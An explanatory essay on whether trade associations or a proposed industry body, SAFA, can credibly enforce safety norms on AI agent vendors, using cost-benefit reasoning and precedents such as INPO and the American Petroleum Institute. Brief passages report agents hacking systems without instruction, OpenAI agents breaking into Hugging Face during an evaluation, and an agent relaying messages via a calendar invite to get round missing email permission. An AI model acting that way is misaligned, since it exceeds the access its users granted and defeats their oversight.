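# Can trade associations credibly enforce safety norms on AI agent vendors?

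## What enforcing a safety norm on an AI agent vendor would take

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks by acting on other systems, such as by sending email, editing files, running code or making payments. A trade association is a body that firms in one industry fund and govern to serve their common interests, and some associations also write safety codes for their members. Whether such a body could hold AI agent vendors to a code, even when breaking it would be profitable, became a practical question in 2026. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a standards body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for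 Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The plan came amid what *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) called a "sudden deluge of alarming news stories about AI agents", including reports of agents that had hacked computer systems without instruction.

### What an agent is and who sells it

Unlike a chatbot, which only replies in writing, an AI agent can make changes in other systems. When a customer asks about a late parcel, an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and email the courier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Such systems can run with little or no human oversight.

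Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, wrote in its reply to NIST that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition yet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers thirty widely used products, applied a four-part working test. A product had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user; pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own; have write access to a computer and choose among tools; and handle vague instructions on new tasks. An industry code would need a similar test, because otherwise a vendor with a borderline product could avoid the rules by calling it an assistant.

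An agent vendor is any company that sells or supplies agents, whether or not it trained the underlying model. OpenAI trains its own models and sells ChatGPT Agent, which runs on them. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a platform called Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models and lets customers build their own agents. A start-up may own only the scaffolding and rent the model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the thirty products they studied depended on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so many vendors were selling behaviour they could only partly control.

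Responsibility is hard to assign along this chain because HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can call, the "harness" that runs it from step to step, and the environment that limits what it can reach. It argues that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does. If that is right, a code that bound only model developers would leave out many of the firms whose choices most affect that damage.

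### Associations, standards bodies, SROs and regulators

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a typical trade association, a not-for-profit that has represented technology firms for more than fifty years. In March 2026 it advised NIST that agents should hold only the permissions they need and that people should confirm consequential actions, and it preferred voluntary, industry-led standards to prescriptive regulation. Such advice is not binding. An association goes further when it adopts an industry code, a set of conduct rules for its members, but it may be poorly suited to enforcing one. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that associations depend on the support of voluntary members, and that many of them mainly lobby to keep the cost of regulation down.

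A standards body writes specifications that anyone may adopt, and usually leaves it to others to check whether they have. Although NIST is a government agency, it does some of this work through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry-funded body that writes rules for firms in its field, checks compliance and disciplines firms that fall short. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) explains that FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA is therefore a supervised SRO, meaning that a government agency can review, change or overturn its rules and penalties. The Commission is a regulator,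 with powers that come from statute.

News coverage often uses these terms interchangeably. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) calls the same plan a "standards body" in its headline and a "self-regulatory body" in its picture caption. The distinction matters for enforcement because a firm that refuses to comply can ignore a voluntary standard without a direct penalty or quit an association, but it cannot withdraw from a regulator's authority.

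### Five norms, and who could see a breach

A code for agents would have to adapt existing cybersecurity rules, not just copy them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who replied to NIST that the old practices remain relevant but need adapting. On what a careful company should do, the replies overlap a good deal with the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Five norms from these two sources would make a plausible code.

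The simplest norm limits what an agent may access or change. CCIA gives the example of an agent that reads reports and so should not be able to write or delete them. A vendor breaches the norm if it ships that agent with full access to the customer's files because one broad permission is easier to build. The customer's IT staff can see this because they grant the access, and so can the company whose service the agent connects to. A private consumer is less likely to check. The norm also has a gap. In an example from Anthropic, an agent without email access relays a message by editing a calendar invitation, which its permissions allow but its user never intended.

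A human approval norm requires an agent to get a person's approval before consequential actions such as payments, deletions and changes to a live system. If the agent skips this step, the user may find out only afterwards, for example from a bank statement. Anyone with an ordinary account can check whether a consumer product asks before it pays, so a rival, a journalist or an auditor could catch a vendor that dropped the step. Business agents that start on their own when an email arrives or a record changes are harder to check. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it. An approval prompt also doesn't prove that the user is exercising judgement. Anthropic warns of consent fatigue, in which users who face hundreds of actions in a session click through every request, and IMDA asks organisations to audit regularly whether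 their human oversight still works.

Activity logs record what an agent did and with which tools. A vendor could breach a logging rule by keeping no record, keeping only a summary, or deleting entries after something goes wrong. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because whoever runs the harness normally keeps the log. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in ten of the thirty products they studied, while twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Websites also keep records of agents' visits, but these help only if the agent identifies itself. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, and six products presented themselves as ordinary Chrome traffic. Poor activity logs would also make the permission and approval rules harder to enforce, because an inspector would need the same logs to prove a breach.

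Testing before release is even harder to observe. A vendor may skip the tests, release the product despite a bad result, or test the underlying model but not the finished agent. Only its own staff and any evaluator it hires would know. Of the 30 products in the same index, 25 had no published internal safety results, three had documented third-party testing, and four had a safety report specific to the agent. A vendor and an inspector could also disagree in good faith about what counts as a test. CCIA complains that there is no standardised testing for agents, and the Council on Foreign Relations article adds that a certificate issued on a single date doesn't work for systems that change between measurements.

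An incident reporting rule would require a vendor to tell the association when one of its agents causes harm, and a vendor would breach it by reporting late or not at all. Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a technical architecture that would combine such reporting with oversight of agents while they run. The victim may know of the harm without knowing that an agent caused it, and the vendor may be the only party able to connect the two. Anthropic observes that the definition of an incident that NIST uses depends on whether an event occurs "without lawful authority", and an agent that does harm with access its user granted arguably has that authority. If a code borrowed this definition, a vendor could leave such a case unreported and still comply.

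### When compliance pays

A vendor that weighs costs and benefits will comply when its gain from a breach is smaller than the penalty it can expect:

G < p × S

G is what the vendor gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that someone catches the breach and the association then punishes it, and S is the size of the sanction, which can range from a private warning to exclusion from the market. If a vendor can win $2 million in extra sales by skipping a month of tests, and the sanction would cost it $10 million, the rule deters it only if p is above one in five. If the association detects half of all breaches but punishes only one in ten of those it detects, p falls to one in twenty, and the sanction would have to exceed $40 million. Enforcement is credible when pS exceeds G for the vendors most tempted to cheat, and when those vendors believe that it does. Lenox draws the same requirement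 from game theory, where models of collective self-regulation depend on a credible threat of punishment.

None of the three terms looks favourable for agents. On G, Anthropic concedes that the incentives around agent tools now reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly". It also argues that large enterprises and regulated industries want security guarantees before they buy, which would reduce the gain for vendors that serve them but do little to change it for others. On p, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each product and found none for 135 of the 240 combinations of product and topic. These gaps leave buyers and rivals with little evidence of whether a vendor complies, though they do not show that it broke any norm, since some vendors may test in private.

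The sanction S cannot exceed what membership is worth to the firm. Lenox notes that antitrust law stops firms from jointly boycotting a competitor, and that a member of a voluntary scheme can avoid punishment by leaving. If membership brings the vendor in the example $3 million in contracts and goodwill, a $10 million fine deters it no more than losing that $3 million would, and p would have to exceed two in three to deter it. Courts and customers can also punish a careless vendor, so an association adds something only where those pressures fall short.

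### Adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding

The condition describes one member and one rule. Voluntary membership brings further trouble, and Lenox sorts it under three headings from economics.

Adverse selection is the tendency of poor performers to join a scheme to look like good ones. A start-up whose browser agent keeps failing customers' security reviews has more to gain from a membership badge than a rival with a clean record. If the association admits anyone who pays the dues, the least safe vendors may be the most likely to join, and buyers may trust them because of the badge.

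Moral hazard arises after a firm joins, because members take less care once membership protects them and nobody checks. For example, a vendor of payroll agents might test thoroughly in its first year, then run fewer tests on the next update after learning that renewal requires only a form it fills in itself. If the agent then pays the wrong people, the vendor can still cite its membership as evidence of care.

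A vendor free rides when it benefits from other vendors' compliance without complying itself. Buyers who cannot tell vendors apart will judge agents as a class, so the money careful vendors spend on safety raises trust in everyone's products. A vendor that stays outside the association, leaves out the approval steps and sells a faster agent still benefits from that trust, and the association cannot sanction it. Because membership is voluntary, tougher audits and heavier sanctions discourage members from slackening but also give them more reason to leave.

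There are three main positions on whether an association can manage all this. The first is that the industry can enforce a code alone. The second is that industry codes mainly protect firms' reputations and shield them from blame or regulation, while changing their conduct little. The third is that an industry body should enforce the code under government supervision, though Steele would give even that a limited place within wider public regulation. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone outside the vendor can detect a breach, whether an association will punish the firms that fund it, and what the state must be ready to do when the association fails or a vendor leaves.

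## The case for enforcement by the industry alone

People who want the industry to police itself usually argue that a vendors' body, despite its faults, could act sooner and with better knowledge than any public agency the United States is likely to create. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, call private standards the most promising "second-best" approach because practical limits rule out the ideal one. Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, comes closer to a theory of enforcement by describing industry organisations that write enforceable rulebooks, audit their members and punish breaches. He expects self-regulation to become a primary means of governing AI in the United States in the near term.

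### Knowledge, speed and sanctions

Vendors' engineers often see an agent's failures before anyone else. An engineer who discovered something like the calendar-invitation workaround could report it to the association, which could add a test for it to the code within weeks. A public agency would first have to hear of the problem, and it would be recruiting from the same small pool of specialists while offering government salaries. According to an essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI.

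The same essay quotes Gavoor's complaint that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) likewise argues that frontier AI (the most capable models) develops on a different timescale from federal rulemaking. An association can change its code by a board vote, which suits agents because vendors constantly alter their tools and permissions. However, a board that can tighten a rule in a month could also loosen it that quickly.

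Gavoor also thinks American agencies have lost some of their power. Companies can challenge a new rule in court when it first harms them, judges mostly no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and agencies face stricter procedures when they seek penalties. AI policy shifts from one president to the next while the states pass a patchwork of laws. These conditions make self-regulation more likely but don't make it effective, so the argument still needs an account of how a private body would punish violators.

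Gavoor points to three levers: membership, certification and access to markets. Their strength depends on buyers. The vendor in the earlier example, which gained $2 million by skipping tests, would lose only $3 million if expelled. If large customers refused to buy agents without the association's certificate, expulsion might cost it $30 million, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it would fall from two in three to one in fifteen. Gavoor suggests that federal agencies could help by tying their own purchases to the industry's benchmarks. That would strengthen the sanction considerably, but it would also give the state a role in enforcement, as a customer.

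BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for several industries, argues in *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation* that trade associations can fill gaps where the law lags behind technology, especially when an independent third party does the checking. One of its examples is the Receivables Management Association International, which certifies debt collectors and debt buyers against requirements stricter than the law's. BBB National Programs earns its income from this kind of oversight, and the article discloses that some of the non-profit's leaders sit on an appeal board for one of the association's certification programmes. The article's examples show that associations can set up enforcement schemes, but it gives no figures on whether certified firms treat debtors better, so it doesn't show that the schemes work.

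### A reputation that competitors share

Knowledge and speed are of little use unless members want to catch each other's violations. Supporters of industry enforcement usually argue that they do, because firms in a risky industry share a reputation and each therefore has a stake in its rivals' conduct.

Suppose ten vendors sell similar agents, and a serious accident at one of them would cost that vendor $50 million in lost sales and each of the other nine $10 million, because nervous customers would cancel orders everywhere. The careless vendor considers its own $50 million and ignores the $90 million the others would lose. If inspections cut the yearly chance of an accident at that vendor from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, they would be worth $4.5 million a year to the other nine, or $500,000 each. An inspection programme costing $2 million would pay for itself, but no single rival would fund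 it. An association can solve that problem by funding the inspections from all the vendors' dues.

In 2026, one AI developer's trouble changed what another could sell, though government action was the cause. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), OpenAI then agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid a similar freeze. The following month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The break-in caused alarm about AI agents in general as well as OpenAI's.

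A shared reputation gives vendors a reason to police only harm that the public notices and blames on the whole industry. A vendor that quietly deletes activity logs does not hurt its rivals until something goes wrong. A competitor's accident can also benefit a vendor if customers can tell the two apart and switch. Lawfare describes competition among the leading AI developers as a race to the bottom on safety, in which each will keep giving up safety at the margin until they have a way to coordinate. Supporters of self-regulation can accept that description, since it is their reason for wanting a common body. The developers already had one, the Frontier Model Forum, and every major laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. Lawfare notes that membership was voluntary and that the forum had no legal authority. A shared reputation was enough to bring these companies together, but it had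 not led them to give anyone power over them.

### How SAFA came about

SAFA began as a proposal for a body with more government involvement. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a federally overseen standards body modelled on FINRA. He wanted industry to provide most of the money, so that the body could afford top engineers and the computing power for large-scale tests. Developers of the most capable models would at first share them with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

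Hassabis also tried to address the risk that firms would learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The body would design its first tests with the developers' help, but later it would write its own, keep them secret and revise them perhaps every quarter. Some tests would check agents for attempts to get round safety guardrails or for signs of deception. He also told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

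The idea attracted support quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did the heads of the technology companies Block and Box (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the FINRA model (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it.

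The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported. By 28 August, Hess (2026) was reporting in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress had stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李's Chinese account of The Information's later reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be partly right. Zuckerberg raised objections with President Trump in the week of 17 August, but The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) says he did not ask Trump to scrap the plan and argued that the body's appointees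 should share the president's light-touch approach. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run the body under either of the models then under consideration.

With the order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, 李 reports. The three had already begun talks, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates to before 12 September, when Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been under way for several weeks, that the companies did not need an antitrust waiver, and that airlines were a precedent for rivals helping each other on safety, according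 to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported the plan for SAFA, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight, so their decision to go ahead without it is only weak evidence that they think private enforcement works better. The decision more closely fits Gavoor's prediction that an industry body will step in when government does not act.

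### What SAFA would do, and what is unsettled

The working group has given SAFA four main tasks, according to 李. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify outside auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the emphasis is on specific tests and audits more than on general ethical principles.

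Testing and incident reporting are the two norms for agents that are hardest for outsiders to observe, so competent auditors could raise the chance of detecting violations where it is lowest. The other three norms, on permissions, human approval and activity logs, are not in the reported list, but an auditor could still examine them if the laboratories' earlier promises covered them.

In late September the working group was still discussing whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. 李 also names several possible scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Some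 of the people on the list had not yet been formally approached.

Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, to take part in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how a private body would apply its standards to a company that had never joined. Smaller developers worry that the founders will write rules that keep competitors out. The Straits Times reported that the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

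The plan also targets companies that develop the most advanced models. HubSpot and most start-ups that rent their models would probably fall outside it, and SAFA would then have no say over the permissions and approval steps in their agents. SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined in late September, so a vendor could not estimate the penalties for a breach.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

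Supporters of private enforcement have a much better example in American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but no clear warning had reached the Three Mile Island crew. The presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined.

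The title of Joseph Rees's standard history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any one plant could ruin them all. The shared-reputation argument is unusually strong here because the public made little distinction between reactors, and a utility could not use a plant worth billions of dollars for another business.

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch control room crews, follow maintenance jobs, read records and interview staff, then compare what they find with INPO's standards, which exceed the legal minimum. The team discusses the problems with the plant's managers, the utility replies with a plan to fix them, and the next team checks whether the problems were fixed.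 The visitors from other utilities are hard to fool because they run similar equipment, and they take good ideas back to their own plants.

After the visit, INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the utility's chief executive in confidence. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every utility's grades by name. A chief executive with a poor grade had to sit through this with the people whose respect he most wanted, and they all knew that his plant put theirs at risk.

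INPO keeps the grades from the public so that plant staff will speak frankly to the inspectors. It also collects confidential incident reports from the plants and circulates the lessons, in order to prevent another failure like the lost warning from Davis-Besse. INPO gave some of these reports to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that it did not publish them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Secrecy probably does improve candour, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO grades its members honestly.

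Insurance adds a financial penalty. *Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and pointed out its link to insurance. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which expects its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A utility that resigned to escape a bad evaluation would therefore put its insurance at risk. Most voluntary schemes have no such deterrent against members leaving to avoid punishment.

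Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, showed how far INPO's pressure could go. In Rees's account, INPO criticised the plant for years and got little response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and in 1988 the company's two most senior executives left. Few trade associations have helped remove the head of a member firm, but INPO succeeded only after the regulator had closed the plant.

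### What happened to safety

The most common measure of INPO's success is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which a protection system detects a problem and stops the reactor. According to industry figures, these fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. Workers' exposure to radiation also fell over that period, and no American plant has since had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

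Several other things changed at the same time. The NRC rewrote many of its own rules after the accident and stationed inspectors at the plants. Operators gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, since a stopped reactor earns nothing. Because every operator joined INPO, there are no non-members for comparison, and INPO's effect cannot be isolated from the figures. Rees traced how particular managers responded to particular evaluations, which makes it plausible that INPO contributed but does not show how much.

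INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

### Was INPO ever purely private?

But INPO has never worked alone. A presidential commission called for something like it, and the utilities set it up while Congress and the public were demanding tougher regulation. The NRC could always fine a utility or close its plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. Rees himself concluded that much of INPO's power rested on the NRC's, because a utility that ignored INPO could expect trouble with the regulator. Similarly, the Deepwater Horizon commission recommended that oil companies create their own safety institute to supplement government oversight. The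 institute would be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the trade association that lobbied for them.

Defenders of self-regulation can reasonably reply that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was already regulating nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and its rules had not produced well-run control rooms. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) added frequent visits by experts, comparison between plants and direct access to chief executives. The NRC relied on INPO enough to leave the training of plant staff largely to INPO's accreditation programme for several years, until a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules. On this view, the industry did most of the daily enforcement, backed by the threat of state action.

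Gavoor's position is compatible with that reading. He expects federal bodies to reinforce self-regulation, and in a passage City Journal quotes, he says companies adopt it "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". Anyone who makes this reply can keep INPO as a precedent but must give up the claim that an industry can manage entirely alone, because a body that relies on its members' fear of something worse works only while that fear lasts.

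In September 2026, the threat of government action against AI companies was real but hard to predict. The order that froze Anthropic's models had shown that Washington could act overnight. Yet Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as a hoax, and Claims Journal rated the odds of Congress passing any AI proposal before the end of the year as slim. A laboratory that ignored a bad SAFA audit would have had much less idea whether anyone in government would respond than a utility that defied INPO, which knew which agency would step in and what it could do.

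## The case that industry codes mainly protect reputations

Firms that share a reputation can protect it by behaving better or by persuading the public that they already behave well. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox use this point to distinguish industry codes from agreements among fishermen to limit their catch. Overfishing hurts fishermen whatever anyone thinks of them, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly when the public blames it, so its trade association can try to improve public opinion without reducing pollution. A vendor whose agent leaks a customer's files is in much the same position as the chemical company. Critics of self-regulation suspect that associations usually choose persuasion, which is cheaper, and produce a reputation shield, a code that protects firms from blame or regulation without doing much to change their conduct.

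### Hiding the bad performers

King and Lenox developed their argument while studying Responsible Care, the health, safety and environmental code that American chemical makers adopted in 1989. Without a code, each firm responds to public pressure in its own way, and the differences give outsiders clues about which firms are careful. A common code removes some of those clues, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Vague requirements strengthen this effect. Responsible Care required firms to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

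Suppose one agent vendor publishes its test results, another describes its approval steps, and a third publishes nothing. A cautious buyer will wonder about the third. If all three then join an association and display its badge on their websites, the buyer may stop checking. The first vendor can still publish its results, but gains less by doing so.

After an accident, a member firm can also point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. Cornell Policy Review's *The Perils of Self-Regulation* makes a similar charge against AI companies, calling their voluntary ethics initiatives "reputational insurance". Such insurance is worth most to the firms most likely to have an accident, which is one reason to expect adverse selection.

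An industry code can hide weak members only while outsiders find it hard to judge individual firms. Agent vendors are hard to judge now, since Staufer and colleagues found no public information on more than half of the safety topics they checked. But a code could require each vendor to publish its test results in a common format, which would make vendors easier to compare. The objection therefore applies to codes that give every member the same badge and keep the results private.

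### Heading off a stricter law

A code can also protect an industry from legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how this happens. Firms first decide how much to improve voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If the firms have already improved enough, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the campaign.

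Suppose a strict law on agents would be worth $100 million to the public, and winning it would cost campaigners $40 million. Without an industry code, the net gain is $60 million, so they campaign. If vendors first adopt a code worth $65 million to the public, the law would add only $35 million, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The vendors avoid the stricter law, and the public gains $65 million instead of a net $60 million. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which pre-empting a law in this way leaves both sides better off. They also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that firms respond to the threat of a law.

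The good result depends on the public knowing what the code delivers. If people believe the code is worth $65 million when it is worth $20 million, they still don't campaign for the law, and they end up $40 million worse off than with it. Misleading the public thus lets the industry pre-empt the law for less money and leaves everyone else worse off. The model also assumes that firms have committed to their improvements before the public decides whether to campaign. A chemical plant that has installed new pollution equipment will probably keep it, but an agent vendor can remove an approval step in its next software update, after public attention has moved on.

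The events leading up to SAFA fit this argument only in part. The White House wanted standards from the three companies first, as in the model. But the companies began by asking for federal oversight, which they would hardly have done if they were trying to avoid regulation altogether. They may, however, have hoped that a federal scheme they designed would forestall a harsher one.

### Raising rivals' costs

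The firms that found an association usually write its first rules, and they can choose rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. A $3 million annual audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a vendor with $3 billion in sales, but half that of a start-up with $6 million. Wilkins (2026) warns in *Fear Itself* that AI companies can use safety as a "moat" against competitors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* adds that the largest firms often lead self-regulation because they can best afford the research and advocacy it takes.

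The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Makers of steel conduit argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. A plastics manufacturer sued the largest steel conduit maker under antitrust law and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Excluded firms therefore have a remedy under antitrust law, although in this case it took eight years.

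A rule is not unfair merely because it costs some vendors more than others. A start-up's payroll agent can empty a customer's account as easily as Google's can, and an exemption for small vendors would leave that customer unprotected. This complaint is also in some tension with the others, since a code that demands almost nothing cannot keep anyone out. But founders can burden newcomers without changing their own conduct if the code requires what they already do, such as running a large internal testing team.

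### The American Petroleum Institute

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. In its report, *Deep Water*, the national commission on the disaster found that the American Petroleum Institute (API) had written many of the industry's safety standards while also serving as its main lobbyist.

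The commission concluded that API's lobbying had compromised its standards. Safety rules cost API's members money, and API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer. Industry officials told the commission that this had weakened API's standards. One said the standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily meet. The Interior Department relied on API's work when it wrote its own regulations, so those regulations had the same weaknesses.

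The history of one API standard closely resembles the pre-emption model. In 1991 the department's offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, considered requiring every operator to adopt a formal safety management plan. API published a voluntary version in 1993, and the agency held off on a requirement. When the agency proposed a mandatory rule in 2009, BP objected that the voluntary programmes were working well. The government made API's version compulsory in October 2010, six months after the blowout.

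The standards also had gaps. Shortly before the blowout, the crew misread the result of a pressure test meant to check that the well was sealed. According to the commission, neither federal regulations nor written industry protocols required the test or explained how to run or interpret it.

This is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but weaker evidence that the conflict caused the disaster. The commission put most of the immediate blame on poor management at BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, and it found that the regulator had neither the money nor the expertise to do its job. It also found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Something about how the United States governed drilling was probably at fault, but European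 countries had different regulators as well as different industry standards.

After the disaster, the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety inside API, although the commission had recommended a separate body. A technology trade association that wrote a binding code for agents while lobbying against regulation would have the same conflict of interest. SAFA would at least be a separate organisation, but its founders also lobby a lot.

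### Alcohol advertising codes

Alcohol producers in many countries follow advertising codes that their own associations wrote. The codes typically prohibit ads that appeal to minors, show heavy drinking or suggest that alcohol brings social success. Advertisements are public, so researchers can check compliance much more easily than they could check how a vendor tested an agent.

*Industry Self-Regulation of Alcohol Marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 19 studies that compared advertisements with a particular code, 25 other studies of content and 57 studies of how much alcohol advertising young people saw. Every content study found material that could harm children or adolescents, and violations were very common in some media.

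The violation rates differ widely between studies. Babor and colleagues (2013) asked fifteen public health professionals to rate 289 beer advertisements broadcast during American college basketball tournaments. Between 35 and 74 per cent broke the Beer Institute's code, depending on the version of the code and the scoring method. Smith, Cukier and Jernigan (2014) checked 1,795 magazine advertisements and judged that only 38, about 2 per cent, broke the industry's codes. The low rate did not reassure them, because many compliant advertisements still used degrading images or promoted risky behaviour. A low violation rate may mean that firms are behaving well or that the code requires little of them.

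The review also found that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had grown even as producers complied better with audience limits. American producers, for example, agreed to advertise only where at least about 72 per cent of the audience was old enough to drink. A programme with ten million viewers could meet that limit with 2.8 million of them under age, and a producer could reach more young people by buying more advertisements. A rule requiring human approval could fail similarly, because a vendor could comply fully while consent fatigue made its prompts useless.

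Health professionals may read a phrase like "appeals to minors" more strictly than an industry panel would, which could inflate the higher rates. The studies also cannot show what producers would have done without a code. But they do show that an industry can keep breaking its own rules for years on television, where anyone can see the violations. Outsiders are much less likely to catch an agent vendor that skips its tests.

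### The critics of AI self-regulation

By September 2026, several public figures were making related arguments about AI, though most did not go as far as saying that industry codes only protect companies' reputations. Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warns against regulation that would entrench a handful of established companies and enrich their investors at the public's expense, though he leaves some room for a self-regulatory organisation.

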